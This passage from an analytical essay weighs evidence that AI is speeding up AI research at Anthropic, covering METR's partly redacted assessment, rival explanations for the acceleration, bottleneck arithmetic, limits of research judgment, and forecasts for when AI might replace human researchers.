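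Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the public part of the evidence. Since October 2025, scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

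METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it, so even a reader with full access might have reached a different figure.

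There are still reasons to trust METR's judgment. It took no payment beyond free use of Claude for the work, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. It was also willing to contradict the company. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

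The evidence above concerns how much AI speeds up research. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

### One speed-up per company

The blogger nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic's progress sped up but suggests a different cause. On the public version of ECI, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then continued at a steady rate. Anthropic's progress shows no speedup in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025. If large-scale RL caused OpenAI's speedup, it may have caused Anthropic's too. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speedup, because they were not good enough then. And if the industry had sped up once from RL and again from AI-assisted research, the best scores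 should now be rising about four times as fast as before 2024, but they aren't.

METR's numbers are compatible with this. If Anthropic was catching up with a change that other companies had already made, including those companies should shrink the acceleration, and it does, from 1.9 to 1.4. OpenAI's staff also have excellent coding agents, so if those agents had a large effect, it should have shown up in OpenAI's AECI scores too. But those scores rose more slowly between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra than between GPT-4o and o3. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pre-training loss started falling faster in 2026, but that may reflect a backlog of delayed improvements.

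The dates fit nostalgebraist's explanation less well, because Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025 and already scored well above its predecessor. For nostalgebraist to be right, Anthropic must have waited about eight more months before using enough RL to change its rate of progress. That is possible, since companies spent very little on RL at first. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster, but a company can move compute from pre-training to RL without using more in total.

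The two explanations could also apply at different times. RL might have started the acceleration in late 2025, with AI assistance taking over as the benefits of RL wore off. METR's account is close to this, but the evidence that AI assistance took over is redacted. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could show a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise unchanged progress, and that a continuing acceleration is visible only when unreleased models are included.

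The acceleration in Anthropic's scores is fairly well established, but its cause is still unclear. If a one-time change in method caused it, the scores should keep rising in 2027 at the new steady rate or a slower one. If AI assistance is the main cause, the rate should increase again as better models speed up the research that produces their successors.

### The steps that stay slow

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI can do eight weeks' worth of the work ten times faster. Those eight weeks shrink to 0.8, but the other two remain, so the project takes 2.8 weeks and goes 3.6 times as fast. If *f* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is how much faster that share becomes,

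overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If AI speeds up only 80% of the work, the whole project can never go more than five times as fast, so making AI faster at that 80% soon adds little. Extending its help to 95% of the work, at the same tenfold speed, nearly doubles the overall gain. The gain therefore depends mostly on how much of AI research stays at human speed or at the speed of the hardware.

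Experiments are one part that may stay slow. A faster researcher does not make a training run finish sooner, and companies have a limited number of chips. One reply is that the researcher can choose better experiments, find bugs before a run starts and stop bad runs early. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model that allows for such substitution. If labor and experiment compute are equally important, the rate at which researchers find better algorithms is proportional to

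√(labor × experiment compute)

Ten times the labor with the same compute makes discovery √10, or 3.2, times as fast, close to the 3.6 in the first calculation. But a hundred times the labor makes it ten times as fast, not the 4.8 in the table. The two calculations differ in whether they allow extra thought to keep making up for a lack of experiments. It probably can for a while, since researchers waste many runs, but probably not without limit, because some algorithms show their value only in large runs, which researchers would still have to do.

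Another reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, though it may be the most important part of the assessment.

Cotra also works backwards to find how much AI must be helping if it has doubled the pace of progress. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, and compute is growing no faster than before. To double the total, algorithms must therefore improve three times as fast if they used to supply half of the progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three, and squares it to get four to nine times as much labor. Researchers also use up the easy ideas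 sooner when they work faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labor, perhaps ten times as much.

Cotra compares this gain to every researcher at Anthropic living through ten days for each day outside. Some of the company's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from its internal models. But Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged even a fourfold gain of this kind very unlikely. Redwood was probably far too skeptical if METR is right about both the acceleration and AI's share of it. If Redwood was roughly right, AI accounts for much less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

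The tenfold figure also depends heavily on the model used to estimate it. If labor counted for two-thirds of discovery and compute for one-third, the four-to-nine range would fall to about three to five. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, calls the estimate very uncertain.

### Research judgment

Judgment is the other part that may stay slow. Researchers have to decide which question is worth months of compute, notice when a good result comes from a mistake, and know when to abandon an idea. RL needs a score, and these decisions are hard to score because the result may take months and nobody sees what would have happened with a different choice.

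The experiments so far suggest that this is a weakness. Training on results narrowed the range of ideas that Si and colleagues' model produced, and Wen and colleagues' agents needed people to keep them from converging. When Kinniment and colleagues had models design AI evaluations, the evaluations were useless. Wen and colleagues expect evaluation design to become the main bottleneck in alignment research once agents can handle ideas and experiments, so weakness there matters more than its share of working hours suggests.

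Agents can make up for poor judgment by running more experiments, but only when the experiments are small. If one in ten of a good researcher's ideas works and one in fifty of an agent's does, the agent needs five times as many experiments for each success. That is feasible when a training run takes two hours, but not when it occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Poor judgment therefore worsens the shortage of experiment compute, and the formula for overall speed-up leaves out this effect because it treats each slow step separately.

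Judgment may also be easier to train than it looks. An AI company has records of thousands of past experiments and could train a model to predict their results, with a program grading the predictions. This would teach the model which ideas tend to work, though not which problems are important. The records only cover the kinds of ideas people have already tried, so the training might help least with the new methods that research most needs.

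Lifland and colleagues expect AI's skill at choosing experiments, which they call "research taste", to improve along with general capability. In the typical run of their model that matches METR's findings, AI had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. That estimate is inferred from the speed of progress, and nobody has tested it directly. METR found that AI could not yet make major autonomous contributions, which is some evidence against the estimate, although median researchers seldom make major contributions either.

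People can keep supplying the judgment themselves. Progress would stay fast, because a few good researchers could direct many agents. But their decisions would then be the bottleneck, and AI would speed up AI research without fully automating it, however large the speed-up became.

### When researchers might be replaced

In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project unanimously forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than his co-authors, had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

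METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR's central figures give about the same number, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, and adding that to 1 gives 1.72. Even Kokotajlo's version of Lifland and colleagues' earlier model had put the chance of so large an effect by November 2026 below 4%. They then made forecasts in several ways.

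| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending self-reported gains in labor | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on METR's estimate of AI's share, Anthropic's account of its own automation, or staff reports of their own productivity. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of the acceleration, several of these forecasts lose their main input. Extrapolating the automation levels also assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the first, but those tasks will probably depend most on judgment.

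The forecasts are also sensitive to small errors. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) proposed measuring how long the extra speed from AI takes to double. Suppose AI made overall progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November. The extra speed grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling every 3.3 months. If the May figure was really 1.4, the extra speed doubled every 7.4 months. The difference between 1.2 and 1.4 is well within METR's uncertainty, but it more than doubles the time to any later milestone.

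Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a similar reason for a somewhat longer forecast. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, because past observations are noisy and small changes in the rate of acceleration move the date a lot. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who has long argued that AI must learn on the job, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

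*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast made before METR's assessment, gives a longer median of three years to human-level general AI and a more specific reason. Time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but the forecast expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when RL takes a sizable share of compute spending. Ord's calculations of the cost of RL support this. However, the slowdown had not clearly arrived by November 2026, and the forecast was made too early to include the fall in pre-training loss or METR's evidence that AI was speeding up research.

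Replacement will probably come after 2027. For it to happen by then, AI's share of the acceleration would have to be as large as METR guesses, and research judgment would have to improve about as quickly as coding did. There is little public evidence that research judgment will improve that quickly. Still, the chance that both conditions hold is high enough to make 2027 a serious possibility.

### Which premises the evidence reaches

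Of the stronger claim's five premises, this evidence best supports the premise that lower loss and more RL produce real capability. Agents have developed new training methods that outperform people's methods on some problems, and engineers at a leading company delegate a large part of their work to agents. The evidence partly supports the premise about long tasks. Wen and colleagues' agents made progress for five days, but they worked on a problem where each experiment left behind code and a score, so they had less to remember than researchers on an open-ended project would.

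There is good support for the premise that the recipe can teach AI to do the parts of AI research that a program can grade, but little support for it when the work is choosing problems, designing evaluations or deciding which large run to attempt. METR may have seen evidence on these last three tasks that Anthropic would not let it publish. The experiments used finished models and very little compute, so they do not test the premises that pre-training will keep improving and that companies can supply the inputs.
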